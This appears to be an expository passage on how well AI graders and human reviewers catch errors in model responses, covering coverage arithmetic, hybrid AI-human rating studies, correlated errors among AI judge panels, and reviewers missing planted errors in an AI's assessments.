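Human coverage may matter less if machines do the checking. An AI grader processes every sentence of a response, so if it recognizes half of all errors, it catches 50 of 100 late ones. Labelers who look at 40 of those 100 errors and notice 60 percent of the ones they look at catch 24. Machines can do better still in some fields, such as mathematics, where a proof checker verifies every line of a proof and a person only has to confirm that the theorem is stated as intended. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference in which people valued AI reviews of research papers partly for flagging technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained that the AI sometimes misread papers.

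Jain and colleagues combined AI and human raters. Their AI rater judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and they used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people. But people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. Sending only those sentences to people, with search results and quotations to help them, raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

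This uses human attention efficiently, but it leaves many errors unread. By these figures, the AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, and people misjudged about 43 of the 280 they received. So roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person checked, and people could not have prevented them by working more carefully on their own share.

Adding more AI graders may not catch the remaining errors, because AI graders tend to make the same mistakes, much as labelers skip the same paragraphs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single grader outperformed a panel, because the others mostly repeated one another's errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single grader. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that AI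 graders' errors can also depend on the order of the responses, so position can affect their judgments even if they read every word.

Unread errors can also distort tests of the grader. Suppose a grader correctly reports 100 errors, half near the start of responses and half near the end, and the developer compares its reports with the errors that labelers found unaided. At the rates used earlier, labelers found 27 of the early errors and 12 of the late ones, so 61 correct reports look like false alarms, 38 of them about late errors. If the developer then adjusts the grader to agree with the labelers, the grader will learn to ignore late errors too.

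Showing people each passage the grader flagged would be better. They would then look at all 100 errors and confirm about 60, at the same rate for early and late ones. To find out what the grader misses, they would also need to search randomly chosen passages it didn't flag, some with planted errors.

People can miss a grader's mistakes even when their task is to check its work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, but did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) than when it was right (17 percent). Some experts apparently recognized an error without changing their own rating, so a developer who looked only at the ratings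 would have missed much of what the experts noticed.
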